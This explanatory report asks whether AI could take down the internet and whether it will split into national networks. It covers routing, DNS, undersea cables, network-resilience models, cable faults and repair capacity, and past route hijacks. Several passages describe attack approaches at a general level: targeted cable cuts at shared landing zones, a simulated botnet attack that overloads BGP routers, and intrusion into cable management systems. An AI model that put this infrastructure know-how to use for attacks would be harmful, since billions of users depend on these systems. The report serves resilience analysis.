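# Could AI Disable the Global Internet, and How Likely Is a Split into National Networks?

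## Deciding what would count as disabling or splitting the internet

The internet is a worldwide collection of separately owned computer networks that exchange data under shared technical rules. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use it, or 76% of the world's population. Two common predictions are that advanced artificial intelligence will take the internet down, or damage it so badly that ordinary life suffers, and that governments will divide it into national networks they control.

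Neither prediction means much without a definition of "down" or "divided". "Down" might mean that a few large websites fail for an afternoon, or that no network can pass data to any other. "Divided" might mean that countries block news sites, as many already do, or that blocs of countries run rival, incompatible technical systems, which none has built.

### Following one request

Suppose someone in Lagos opens a Lisbon bookshop's website on a phone. The phone connects by radio to an access provider, in this case a mobile operator. The operator's network is an autonomous system, meaning a network that one organisation runs under one routing policy. Universities, banks and cloud companies also have autonomous systems. An automated count posted to RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, showed 79,972 of them on 5 December 2026. Most handle only their own traffic, while 11,244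 also carry traffic for others. The average path from the router in Japan that does the counting ran through 4.7 networks.

So the operator in Lagos may well have no direct link to the network where the bookshop's site sits, and its routers must choose which neighbour to hand the data to. They do this using the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. *BGP in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how it works. Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the announcement with those it already holds, keeps the best path, and announces that path onward with itself as the next hop. When a network loses a path, it sends a withdrawal. The neighbour then searches its stored announcements for another path and announces that one, or passes the withdrawal on if there is none. Traffic can therefore move around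 a fault without anyone giving an order. There is also no master list of routes, because every network sees a slightly different set.

Routers work with numeric addresses, but the customer has typed a name. The domain name system, or DNS, converts the name into an address. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server run by the mobile operator or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no recent answer in memory, it starts from the DNS root, the top of the naming system, which gives the location of the servers for each top-level domain such as .com or .pt. It then queries the Portuguese registry's servers, and finally the server that holds the shop's address. According to *Root Server System Operational Information* (2024), 12 independent organisations operate the 13 root name servers. Each "server" is a service that runs at many sites under one address, and the routing system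 carries a query to whichever site is closest in network terms. Make Tech Easier (2026) reports 2,003 working copies in August 2026.

Data travelling between Nigeria and Portugal will almost certainly run through an undersea cable, a bundle of glass fibres about as wide as a garden hose. Landing stations on the coast connect the cable to networks on land. TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, counts 596 cable systems in service. Private companies own most of them, alone or in groups, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are now major investors. The firm says cables carry over 99% of intercontinental data. In *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?*, Mauldin (2023) traced the figure used in the press back to TeleGeography's own website, which had cited only a US government estimate that satellites made up 0.37% of American international capacity. Cables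 clearly carry nearly all data between continents, but the exact percentage is less certain than the 99% figure suggests.

The request then reaches a data centre, which probably belongs to a hosting or cloud company rather than the bookshop. Before the page loads, the browser checks the site's TLS certificate, a signed statement that lets it confirm it has reached the real site over an encrypted connection. A certificate authority signs the statement, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust. If the check fails, the customer sees a warning screen instead of the shop, even if every cable and router along the way is working.

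No one in this chain controls all of it, so an attacker has no central switch to turn off. The mobile operator has no authority over the cable's owners, who have none over the root operators, and the bookshop probably could not name most of the companies involved. But some parts are shared. Thousands of unrelated businesses may rent space from one cloud company, and name lookups everywhere start from the same root.

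### What headlines merge

A headline that AI had "taken down the internet" could describe three quite separate events.

The attacker might have hijacked many machines. The usual tools are a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help) and a botnet (a set of hijacked machines under one controller). A very large botnet is dangerous, but it does not by itself cut anyone off. The machines' owners often notice nothing, and the controller needs a working network to send commands.

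Popular services might also have become unavailable. This can result from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, or from a software fault at a cloud company. To a customer in Lagos, it looks like an internet outage because the page does not load. But the network routes from Lagos to Lisbon still exist, and sites that depend on other machines open normally.

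The remaining possibility is that networks have stopped exchanging traffic. Severed cables, power loss, and withdrawn or false BGP announcements can all cause this. Such failures show up in routing data, which a crashed website ordinarily does not affect. When fire broke out in a Cairo telecoms hub in July 2025, APNIC recorded a sudden routing anomaly in four Egyptian networks.

A small failure can grow into a large one. Hijacked machines can flood a service with traffic, and a big enough flood can congest the links between networks. Routing problems can also spread. APNIC explains that a router which receives updates faster than it can process them falls behind and may eventually discard some. Because BGP has no periodic refresh, the router then stays out of step with its neighbours. In the worst case it sends traffic around in loops, which fill the links and can set off more outages. But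 each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, so a count of infected machines is not enough to show that networks would go offline.

### How many people, and for how long

For judging the first prediction, two levels of failure are useful. Both are working definitions, and a careful person could draw the lines elsewhere.

Serious global degradation means that at least a quarter of the world's internet users (about 1.6 billion people, based on the ITU estimate) lose basic online services, such as messaging, payments or the web, for at least a day. Global collapse means that most users in most countries cannot reach services outside their own provider's network for more than a week.

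The lower level depends on what people can do online, so the cause of the loss does not matter. If one bad software update stopped payments and messaging for 1.6 billion people for a day, that would qualify even if BGP kept working normally. Failures of individual services are much less likely to cause collapse, because some other site nearly always still works. Collapse would probably require a failure in routing, naming or encryption, or in the underlying cables and power supply.

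Reach matters because some part of the internet is always broken. TeleGeography reports an average of four cable faults a week worldwide, and most people never hear of them. When a volcanic eruption severed the cable to Tonga, the country's cash machines stopped working. That was a national emergency for Tonga, but it affected a tiny share of the world's internet users. The "most countries" requirement also excludes an outage confined to China and India, which would pass the 1.6 billion mark but still fall well short of a global collapse.

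An outage's length helps determine whether it is a nuisance or changes how people live. A shop can take cash for an afternoon, but over a week, deliveries, wages and hospital supplies start to depend on whether anybody kept a way of working offline. How long an outage lasts depends partly on its cause. Engineers can reverse a bad configuration in hours if they can still get into their own systems, whereas cable repairs take from days to months, depending on the place and the damage (UN News, 2026).

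Neither level includes a cause, so a forecast about AI has to add one. If a criminal group uses an AI system to find a software flaw but carries out the attack by hand, some people will call it an AI attack and others will not. The reasonable test is whether the failure would have happened at that scale without the AI.

### Four degrees of division

The second prediction needs a different scale, because a divided internet can work perfectly well inside each piece. Four degrees cover the range:

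- Filtering: the authorities block chosen sites or services while the national network stays joined to the rest.
- Shutdown: an authority orders a deliberate cut in access, usually a temporary one.
- Standing separation: ordinary users of a national network normally reach only domestic or approved services.
- Full split: national or bloc networks use their own naming, addressing or protocols, and these no longer work together.

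These are also working definitions, and they are not ranked by how much harm they cause. A total shutdown hurts people more per day than filtering does, but it ends. The word "normally" distinguishes standing separation. A government that cuts foreign access during a week of protests has ordered a shutdown. If the same restriction is still normal a year later, it has become standing separation, possibly without any announcement.

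After filtering, a shutdown or even standing separation, a government that changed its mind could in principle lift the blocks and restore the links, because the equipment on both sides would still follow the same protocols. After a full split, engineers would also have to rebuild one side or install equipment to translate between the two. Reach matters here, as it does for outages, because separating a network of a few thousand users is very different from separating one of a billion.

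### Sorting division by its source

The best-known classification, from Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter's white paper for the World Economic Forum, *Internet Fragmentation* (2016), instead sorts cases by where the obstacle comes from. Technical fragmentation covers conditions in the underlying infrastructure that stop systems from fully exchanging data or working consistently at every end point. Governmental fragmentation covers state rules and direct actions that limit or block people's use of the internet to publish, share or find information. Commercial fragmentation covers business practices that do the same. *Internet Fragmentation* describes the technical cases as mostly fragmentation "of" the internet and the other two as mostly fragmentation "on" it, but acknowledges that the boundary blurs.

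"Internet Fragmentation: An Overview" lists 28 examples of fragmentation, of which 12 are technical, 10 governmental and 6 commercial. The technical examples include company firewalls, corrupted routing, certificate authorities that produce false certificates, and possible rival DNS roots. The governmental examples include blocking websites, cutting international links, and requiring data to stay inside a country. The commercial examples include geo-blocking, where a company shows content only in certain places, and "walled gardens", closed platforms that users cannot easily leave.

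This scheme is good for tracing causes, and it has lasted. *A Splintered Internet?* (2024), from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, uses nearly the same three headings. The scheme is less useful for forecasting because it puts an office firewall in the same category as a rival root backed by a great power. Drake and colleagues recognized this problem. They add that cases also differ in whether they exist yet or are only possible, whether anyone intended them, how deep they go, and whether they do harm at all, and they write that sustained fragmentation should generally worry people most. Drake (2017) later stressed that fragmentation is not all-or-nothing, and the four degrees above are an attempt to divide up the range. Filtering, shutdowns and standing separation would all be governmental in the 2016 scheme, while a full split would be a technical condition, most likely with a governmental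 cause.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks "fragmentation" is mostly the wrong word, as he argued in a 2017 book, *Will the Internet Fragment?*, and in shorter pieces. In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, he observes that the same concept supports both the conclusion that the internet has always been fragmented and the conclusion that it never will be. Every autonomous system already decides whom to connect with and what to let in, so in that sense the pieces have always been separate. A European Parliament study, *'Splinternets'*, calls the internet "by definition technically divided". Yet all the pieces use the same protocols, above all the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data from one network to another.

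Mueller (2020) therefore counts the internet as fragmented only if the world is divided between incompatible protocols at that network layer, and he saw no such division. He attributes this to network effects. A network is worth more the more people it reaches, so whoever leaves gives up most of the value. He argues that states are really pursuing "alignment", an attempt to make authority over networks match their legal borders. He thinks they cannot fully succeed, because a state that wanted to be sovereign online would have to either cut its foreign links and become a "digital island", which would be too damaging for any major economy, or rule everyone's network.

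Mueller's reviewers accept much of this. Hill, in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, agrees that firewalls and brief outages have always kept some end points from reaching others, and credits Mueller with identifying the real question of how far internet policy should follow national borders. But Hill, a former ITU official, is less alarmed than Mueller by alignment with those borders. He argues that state influence was inevitable because most laws and nearly all enforcement are national, and that country-code domains have followed borders for years. Budnitsky (2017) complains that Mueller examines governments closely but hardly examines large technology companies, which largely leaves out the commercial category of the 2016 scheme.

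The bigger problem for estimating probabilities is that the strict test misses so much. Taken literally, it would not count a country as split off if it cut every foreign cable but kept using IP at home, even though its citizens could reach nobody abroad. Mueller calls this case a digital island and excludes it from his definition of fragmentation. He is persuasive on the narrower point that blocked websites are not evidence of a coming technical break. He also became less certain over time. In the earlier essay, he argued that network effects had always defeated any systemic rupture and would continue to do so, but by 2020 he thought the conflict between the United States and China "could very well lead in that direction".

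### Whether it is already happening

Farsight's *Welcome To The Splinternet* defines a split broadly. It counts content filtering, local data storage rules, domestic routing and requirements to use local suppliers, and concludes that the splinternet is "here to stay". Mueller lists the same four items as parts of alignment, so the two accounts agree almost entirely about what governments do but disagree about what to call it.

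CircleID's *The Fractured Web*, an opinion article by Prince Zutah, argues that treating fragmentation as a future risk is outdated. Its best evidence is a count by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners of 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since they began tracking in 2016. The count is strong evidence that governments cut access more often than they used to, but it does little to show that the internet is dividing permanently, because shutdowns usually end and the same networks come back.

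How likely a split is depends on which of the four degrees is meant. Filtering is routine and shutdowns are frequent. Standing separation already exists, and CircleID cites North Korea's domestic network, Kwangmyong, as the familiar extreme. A full split has not happened. Two experts who agree on every fact could reasonably put the chance of "a splinternet by 2035" at 100% and close to zero, if they mean different degrees by it. The uncertainty is about how many more people will come to live under standing separation, and for how long.

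## Checking how much damage the cables and network structure can absorb

How easily AI could take down the internet depends partly on how much has to break before the surviving networks can't reach one another. Physicists have tried to work this out by modeling the internet as points connected by links, but cable companies have more practical evidence because their cables break every week.

### The case that a few hubs hold everything together

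The best-known argument for fragility comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared two networks, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, joined by 20,000 links. In one network, the links are placed at random, so most nodes have about the same number. The other, a "scale-free" network, grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. As a result, most nodes have only a few links, while a small number of hubs have a great many.

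They then deleted nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining ones. Deleting a random 5% of the scale-free network changed almost nothing, because a randomly chosen node nearly always has few connections. Deleting the best-connected 5% doubled the average path length, and deleting about 18% in the same way broke the network into many isolated pieces.

The physicists ran the same test on a real map of the internet's autonomous systems, with 6,209 networks and 12,200 links. Removing 2.5% of the networks at random left the average path between networks unchanged, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke into disconnected pieces once about 3% of the networks, fewer than 200, were removed in order of connectedness. Three percent of today's nearly 80,000 autonomous systems would be about 2,400, but there is no good reason to expect a threshold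 from a map made in 2000 to hold now.

### How much random failure it would take

Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out the case of random breakdowns mathematically in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*. If you follow a link from somewhere in the main connected body to the node at its far end, the path can continue if that node has another link. The body therefore holds together as long as nodes reached this way have at least two links on average, one leading in and one leading out.

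Hubs sit at the end of many links, so following links finds them more often than picking nodes at random would. For this reason the average that matters is the mean of the squared link counts divided by the plain mean. Call it k. If a share f of all nodes fails at random, the survivors lose some of their links, and the average falls to k(1 − f) + f. Setting that equal to two gives the share that must fail before the network falls apart:

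f = 1 − 1/(k − 1)

Suppose nodes have four links on average, which is close to the 3.9 implied by the 2000 map's counts. If the links are placed at random, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The mean square is then 16 + 4 = 20, so k = 20/4 = 5 and f = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the nodes have to fail.

If the mean stays at four but hubs raise the mean square to 400, then k = 100 and f = 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99. The network has no more links than before, but random failures would have to remove nearly all of its nodes to break it apart. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the internet, which they took to have more than a million nodes, has a threshold above 99%.

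That number marks only the point where the last large group of connected networks disappears, and the group keeps shrinking until then. With 98% of networks down, nearly everyone would be offline, even if the remaining networks could still reach each other. If failures fell evenly across users, a quarter of users would lose service, the threshold for serious global degradation, when a quarter of the networks failed. The formula also assumes that links are placed at random, whereas engineers decide where real links go.

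The two groups of physicists disagree about the plain random network, too. Albert and colleagues reported that one with four links per node fell apart after about 28% of its nodes were removed at random, while the formula gives 75%. Cohen and colleagues point out that their method reproduces a result mathematicians already had for this case, so the 28% is probably too low. This disagreement doesn't affect the test on the real map. In a follow-up, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues add that deliberately removing the best-connected nodes does real harm even before the network reaches its breaking point.

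### The engineers' reply

In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), Doyle, Alderson and colleagues objected that a list of link counts does not reveal where the hubs are. They drew several small networks with identical link counts but different wiring. One had its hubs in the middle, as the physicists assumed, while another had them at the edge. They copied the second network's core from Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network that published exact details of its routers and links.

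Real networks are likely to resemble Abilene for two reasons. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few very fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are also expensive, so engineers combine traffic onto as few of them as they can. Routers in the core therefore have few, fast links. Routers with hundreds of links sit near the customers, where they combine traffic from many slow connections.

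In Doyle and colleagues' calculations, the network with its hubs at the edge could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with hubs in the middle. Even after heavy damage to its most important routers, it carried more than the other network did when intact. When it lost a router with many links, only the slow connections attached to that router were cut off. They concluded that the real internet would not split into separate pieces "unless massive losses occurred".

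Part of the dispute arises because the two sides use different maps. A node on the Notre Dame map is an organisation's whole network, while a node for Doyle and colleagues is a single router. A hub on the Notre Dame map may be a carrier with equipment in dozens of cities, which an attacker can't remove by destroying one machine or building. Reaching the 3% threshold would therefore require nearly 200 of the best-connected operators to fail completely at the same time, which is much harder to cause than the phrase "a few hubs" suggests.

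Even so, some autonomous systems carry traffic for thousands of others, and losing them would do far more damage than losing the same number at random. The difference is hard to calculate from the number of links each system has. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three maps of autonomous systems with rewired versions of each, and found that the distribution of these link counts was not enough to determine how well a network survives. Networks with closely linked hubs tended to do better.

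Doyle and colleagues made the most useful point for judging AI almost in passing. The internet copes much better with parts that "fail off", or disappear, than with parts that "fail on", or keep running but do the wrong thing. Its protocols are designed to expect absences and send traffic another way. Hijacked machines, worms and denial-of-service attacks are examples of failing on, and an intruder who controls a router can misuse the mechanisms that make the system robust.

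### What breaks cables, and who mends them

Neither side's model includes oceans. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 607 undersea cable systems in service and 102 planned as of September 2026. Only 14 of the systems in service cross the Atlantic. TeleGeography's latest printed map (2026) marks 1,893 landing stations, including those for planned cables.

Undersea cables usually suffer about four faults a week, or roughly 200 a year. TeleGeography attributes the vast majority to accidents, above all those involving fishing gear and ships' anchors. Trawlers drag heavy metal doors along the seabed to hold their nets open, and the doors snag cables. A dragging anchor can do more damage because the ship keeps moving. In 2008 an oil tanker off Sicily dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres and damaged six cables. About 98% of faults happen within 200 nautical miles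 of a coast, where people fish and anchor. Annual repairs have fallen slightly over the past decade, even though the total length of cable has grown by more than half.

To mend a cable, a ship sails to the fault, hooks the cable with a grapnel and lifts both ends aboard. Technicians then splice in a new length, fusing each glass fibre separately. TeleGeography counts 62 cable ships, including those that lay new cables. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, put the number equipped for repairs at about 22. At 200 faults a year, each of those ships would make about nine repairs, or one every 40 days.

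The average wait between a fault and the start of work on it is about six weeks. TeleGeography blames permits more than distance, since sailing time is only a small part of the delay. If 200 faults a year each wait six weeks, about 25 are waiting at any moment. Most internet users never notice, because operators move the traffic to spare capacity on other cables.

Spare capacity runs out when several cables on one route fail together. Nikolich and Gallo cite Vietnam, where five international cables were damaged within a short time in early 2023 and full restoration took nine months. Tonga, which had less spare capacity, was isolated for five weeks after the 2022 eruption, and complete repairs took almost 18 months. Nikolich and Gallo argue that an enemy could succeed by damaging cables in several places faster than ships could repair them, without destroying the whole system.

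Governments could waive permits in a global emergency, so the six-week average probably overstates the delay that ships alone would cause. War would lengthen the delay, because crews may refuse to enter a conflict zone or fail to get insurance for it. One of the three operators that maintain cables in much of the Pacific is majority-owned by a Chinese state-controlled group, and Nikolich and Gallo note that Beijing could decline to send its ships. The US Navy retired its own cable ship, *Zeus*, in 2025.

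### Backups that share a beach

A company that buys capacity on two cables may think it has a backup even though both cables come ashore at the same place. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this "illusory resilience". For 68 cable systems on 12 long-distance routes, they checked whether both systems in each pair on the same route had landing points inside one zone with a 25-kilometre radius.

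| Route | Pairs of cables sharing a landing zone |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 100% |
| India–Gulf | 100% |
| Red Sea | 81% |
| Baltic | 67% |
| Transpacific | 52% |
| Transatlantic | 31% |

The test identified 10 of 11 pairs of cables with documented damage in the same incident in 2024. The low transatlantic figure fits TeleGeography's account that newer cables on that route land in Virginia and South Carolina as well as around New York. The largest clusters are at Tuas in Singapore and Chikura in Japan, each with 11 systems in one zone.

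Buildings on land have the same weakness. Of the 47 large network operators that Sahoo and Acharya examined, 18 list equipment at a single data-centre campus in Marseille. A fire there would hit many supposedly independent suppliers at once, though it would not necessarily cut off all 18, since most have other sites.

### The Red Sea, the Baltic and the Gulf

Analysts worry most about the chokepoint in the Red Sea. *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (Cochrane, 2026) puts the share of global traffic that passes through Egypt and the Red Sea at about 30%. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as traffic, but few other routes connect Europe and Asia as directly.

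Several cables there failed together in 2024. Sahoo and Acharya replayed the public routing records for the hour around the damage and found 648,101 route withdrawals, affecting more than 23,000 networks. Much of that was noise. They traced one spike, in which 22,489 networks seemed to withdraw routes within a single minute, to the recording equipment. The actual disruption was more gradual. Groups of East African networks lost routes in different minutes, and the largest network that relied on one of the damaged cables kept withdrawing routes throughout the hour.

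The Baltic damage later in 2024 was even more spread out in time, because the two cables, C-Lion1 and BCS East–West, broke about 18 hours apart. Across all the 2024 incidents, the researchers picked 12 pairs of network groups that they expected to be affected together, but no pair showed a spike in route withdrawals in the same minute. The cuts clearly did not disconnect whole regions at once. However, routing records are a poor guide to how much service worsened, because a route can stay up while the cable beneath it is severely congested.

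Measurements of which computers stayed reachable are more direct. In *Bitcoin Under Stress*, Wu and Neumueller (2026) matched 68 confirmed cable faults between 2014 and 2025 with records of the computers that run the Bitcoin network. In 87% of cases, fewer than 5% of those computers were affected. Bitcoin computers cluster in well-connected places, so this understates the harm to countries like Tonga. Syria, like Tonga, has little spare capacity. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reported severe disruption to subscribers across the country when a cable from Tartous to Alexandria failed in what the state operator called sabotage.

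Deliberate attacks on cables have become a more serious possibility. In January 2025 a cargo ship, the *Vezhen*, dragged its anchor through a cable between Sweden and Latvia, though Swedish prosecutors attributed this to broken equipment and bad weather. Anchor damage fell sharply that year, after Sweden, Finland and Estonia began investigating ships more aggressively. In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States interrupted a Russian exercise near Svalbard in the Arctic. According to a Reuters report carried by MarineLink, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), Russian submersibles were simulating the use of a secret weapon against cables.

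Cochrane reported in May 2026 that the war with Iran had not yet damaged any cable in the Strait of Hormuz. By October, Iranian officials had said that Tehran had plans to target the Gulf's cables, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* (2026).

### How many cables would have to go

Wu and Neumueller also simulated larger losses. Their model joins 225 countries by undersea cables and land borders, then removes cables until more than 10% of Bitcoin computers with known locations lose contact with the main network. When cables are removed at random, this takes 72% to 92% of them, depending on the year. An attacker who starts with the cables that most paths depend on needs to remove only 20%. This result, based on a map of real cables, matches physicists' earlier finding that networks withstand random failures better than targeted attacks.

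A fifth of today's 607 cable systems would be about 120, or 20 times as many as the tanker damaged off Sicily. Disabling that many would take a fleet, or a state with submarines and plenty of time. But the model treats a country as connected if any link survives, however congested, so users would suffer long before their country was disconnected in the model.

Losing every undersea cable would not by itself meet the definition of global collapse, because people could still reach other networks in their own country and often across land borders. It would probably count as serious global degradation, since so many payments, messages and logins depend on computers on another continent. Regional disruption is a more realistic danger. A few well-placed cuts around the Red Sea and the Gulf could slow or stop foreign services for hundreds of millions of people while most of Europe and America carried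 on.

### What satellites could carry

Satellites could keep a small part of this running. TeleGeography describes them as a vital emergency backup for essential uses, but estimates that sending data by cable is 2,800 times cheaper. The old estimate put satellites at 0.37% of American international capacity, although satellite networks have grown since. A government that rationed satellite capacity could probably keep emergency calls, bank transfers and short messages going, but it could not support video, cloud storage or ordinary web use for a whole population.

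Satellites also need ground stations, some of which depend on cables. A major station on Svalbard serves Europe, the United States and Japan. The Russian submersibles were practising against the two undersea cables that connect the islands to mainland Norway.

### A few large customers

Telephone companies once shared ownership of most cables. Now the big technology companies pay for many of the new ones, and a handful of these companies use 74% of the world's international capacity. They often pay for a cable, then sell spare fibres to other networks or swap fibres with them. Their investment has added many new routes, and outages cost them so much that they have good reason to spread their cables out.

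It also means decisions by a few firms affect how much backup capacity everyone else has. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* raises the question of who is accountable when private companies own so much and international oversight is so fragmented. Construction is even more concentrated, with four companies (SubCom, ASN, NEC and HMN Tech) building the vast majority of systems.

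### What AI adds

Cutting a cable takes a ship, a submersible or a person with tools, so an AI system cannot do it by itself. Better software does not make ships, submersibles or people with tools much more common.

A well-aimed attack does much more damage, but an attacker probably wouldn't need AI to choose targets, because the necessary information is already easy to get. Cable companies publish the routes of their cables so that fishing crews can avoid them, and Sahoo and Acharya found the crowded landing zones using free data and an analysis that takes minutes at most on a workstation.

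Software is a more plausible way to attack the cables. The lasers that send data through a cable sit in landing stations, and operators monitor and configure this equipment through management systems. An intruder who controlled those systems might be able to stop traffic on an undamaged cable. One software flaw could also affect many cables on the same day, which an anchor can't do. There are only four main cable builders, so some operators probably use the same software, but that is far from showing that one break-in would give access to every operator's systems. The fiber would also still be intact, so engineers could restore service from land without waiting six weeks for a ship, unless the intruder had ruined equipment that was hard to replace.

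Ships depend on software too. The crew of the *Vezhen* did not notice the dragging anchor because the autopilot corrected for the pull. That was an accident, but someone who tampered with a ship's controls might cause similar damage on purpose. Each ship would still damage only a few cables at a time.

The most worrying scenario is a state physically cutting cables while its AI systems attack the computers that locate faults and direct repair ships, which would prolong the outage caused by the cuts. To cause a worldwide outage mostly on its own, AI would have to attack something that networks everywhere use and that software can reach directly, and cables don't fit that description well.

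## Checking the shared systems for routing, naming and encryption

Every network depends on shared systems for routing, naming and encryption. An attacker can reach these remotely, whereas cutting cables takes ships. Routing and naming have both failed before, and there are records of how far those failures spread and what stopped them. There is no similar record for encryption, but in 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind it.

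### Why routers accept false routes

BGP has no built-in way to check an announcement. If a network announces a block of addresses that belongs to someone else, its neighbours may accept the route and pass it on. Routers also use the most specific route they have, so they choose a false announcement for a small block over a true one for the larger block that contains it, however far away the false one comes from.

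In April 1997 a router at MAI Network Services, a small American provider with the autonomous system number 7007, took in much of the internet's routing table, split it into small address blocks and announced them as its own. Its upstream carrier, Sprint, passed the announcements on, and traffic from many countries was sent to a router that could not carry it. Staff soon unplugged the router, but the false routes kept circulating among other networks for hours.

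The best-documented case began on 24 February 2008, after Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a dead-end route for 256 of YouTube's addresses. The route should have stayed inside Pakistan, but it leaked to PCCW, a Hong Kong carrier, which passed it on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer routes for smaller blocks of addresses, so routers everywhere chose it over YouTube's own route, which covered 1,024. The RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry, later reconstructed the timing from its routing records. The false route went out at 18:47 UTC. YouTube began announcing the same 256 addresses at 20:07. At 20:18 it added two blocks of 128, which restored the correct route on routers that accepted blocks that small. PCCW withdrew the Pakistani routes at 21:01, a little over two hours after the start.

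Accidents like this still happen. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, runs a free name-lookup service at the address 1.1.1.1. On 27 June 2024, a Brazilian network announced that address as its own, and a large carrier treated the announcement as a request to discard the traffic. A minute later, another Brazilian network leaked Cloudflare's real route to providers that should not have received it. Cloudflare found more than 300 affected networks in 70 countries, but estimated that less than 1% of users in Britain and Germany were affected. The leak took more than seven hours to clear completely.

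The 1997 router announced false routes to addresses all over the internet, while the later ones diverted traffic for one company. Many operators now limit how many routes they accept from a customer, and a flood like the one in 1997 exceeds the limit and closes the connection.

A failure inside a very large carrier is harder to contain. On 30 August 2020, a faulty filtering rule made routers at CenturyLink, one of the biggest carriers, repeatedly drop their BGP connections for about five hours. Other networks struggled to route around the failure because CenturyLink kept announcing routes that no longer worked. This is the "failing on" that Doyle and colleagues worried about. Cloudflare measured a 3.5% fall in worldwide traffic. If traffic is a fair stand-in for users, serious global degradation would require about seven such failures at once, lasting almost five times as long.

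BGP can also spread the effects of a fault in router software. In August 2010, the RIPE NCC and Duke University sent out an experimental announcement that was unusual but valid. One family of Cisco routers corrupted it before passing it on, and neighbouring routers closed their connections when they received the malformed message. About 1% of the world's address blocks became unstable before the researchers stopped the experiment after roughly half an hour. This accident may be more relevant to AI risk than the famous hijacks, because an AI system that is good at finding software flaws might find a worse one of the same kind, and BGP would carry the harmful message to distant routers that the attacker could not contact directly. But routers from different makers rarely share a flaw, and operators can filter out the message once they identify it.

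### The attack that researchers simulated in 2011

Schuchard, Mohaisen and colleagues described the most ambitious routing attack in the research literature in *Losing Control of the Internet* (2011). BGP neighbours regularly send each other messages to confirm that their link works. If a router receives none for a set time, it treats the link as failed and withdraws the routes that used it. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could cause this by congesting the link with ordinary traffic so that the messages get lost.

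Schuchard and colleagues simulated an attacker who congested many well-chosen links at once, so that the routers on each link lost their connection. Each lost connection sets off a burst of route withdrawals. Traffic then moves elsewhere, the congestion clears, and the routers reconnect, which sets off a burst of new announcements. The attacker congests the link again and the cycle repeats. In the simulation, a botnet of 250,000 machines produced so many updates that core routers, which normally handle an update in a fraction of a second, fell hours behind. Routers that far behind send data along paths that no longer exist.

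The result assumes that routing messages share a queue with the traffic that congests the link, but many operators configure their routers to put these messages in a priority queue. It also assumes that routers have a fixed processing capacity and that no engineer shuts a connection or filters the flood. Mark Handley, a network researcher at University College London, told *New Scientist* at the time that such an attack could cause significant disruption, but he doubted that the internet would behave as the simulation did, because the simulation simplified so much.

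As a partial defence, Schuchard and colleagues proposed stopping routers from treating silence as a sign of failure, but a router would then be slower to notice a link that really had failed.

Nobody has carried out the attack in the 15 years since. That is weak evidence that it would fail, because people who control large botnets usually want to make money, and they can't extort anyone over a network that has stopped working. The simulation gives good reason to think that overloaded routers could spread a failure, but the figure of 250,000 machines is a poor guide to how many the attack would need today.

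### How far signed routes have got

The main defence against false routes is RPKI, a system of signed records that lets networks check who may announce a block of addresses. The holder of a block publishes a record naming the autonomous system that may announce it and the smallest part of the block it may announce. Networks that check incoming routes against these records drop any route that contradicts a record, treating it as invalid. They accept routes with no record, which count as unknown, because rejecting them would cut off everyone who has not published records yet.

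If YouTube could have published such a record in 2008, any network that checked it would have dropped the Pakistani route. Cloudflare did have a record for its lookup service in 2024, so the false claim to 1.1.1.1 was invalid and spread only through networks that did not check. But the leaked route correctly named Cloudflare as the origin, so it passed the check even though it went through networks that should not have carried it. Engineers are adding another kind of signed record, in which each network lists its upstream providers, to catch leaks like this one.

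Kentik, a network-monitoring company, reported in May 2024 that records covered more than half of all routes to IPv4 addresses, the older and still widely used kind. A White House plan for routing security, published that September, put coverage at about 70% in Europe and 39% in North America. Checking routes against the records matters as much as signing the records, and it is harder to measure. Kentik's Doug Madory estimated in 2022 that checks by the largest carriers cut the spread of an invalid route by half to two thirds.

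So RPKI protects many networks from other networks' routing mistakes. It gives much less protection against an intruder who controls a provider's own routers and can withdraw genuine routes or misdirect traffic without announcing anything invalid. The internet has not been tested by an attacker, human or AI, who does this at hundreds of providers on the same day. Every repair described above relied on engineers who could trust their own equipment and contact the people running other networks.

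### Flooding the root servers

Every name lookup ultimately depends on the DNS root, which makes it an obvious target. But a flood of traffic from machines in Brazil mostly reaches the copies of the root nearest to Brazil, and users elsewhere keep getting answers from the copies near them.

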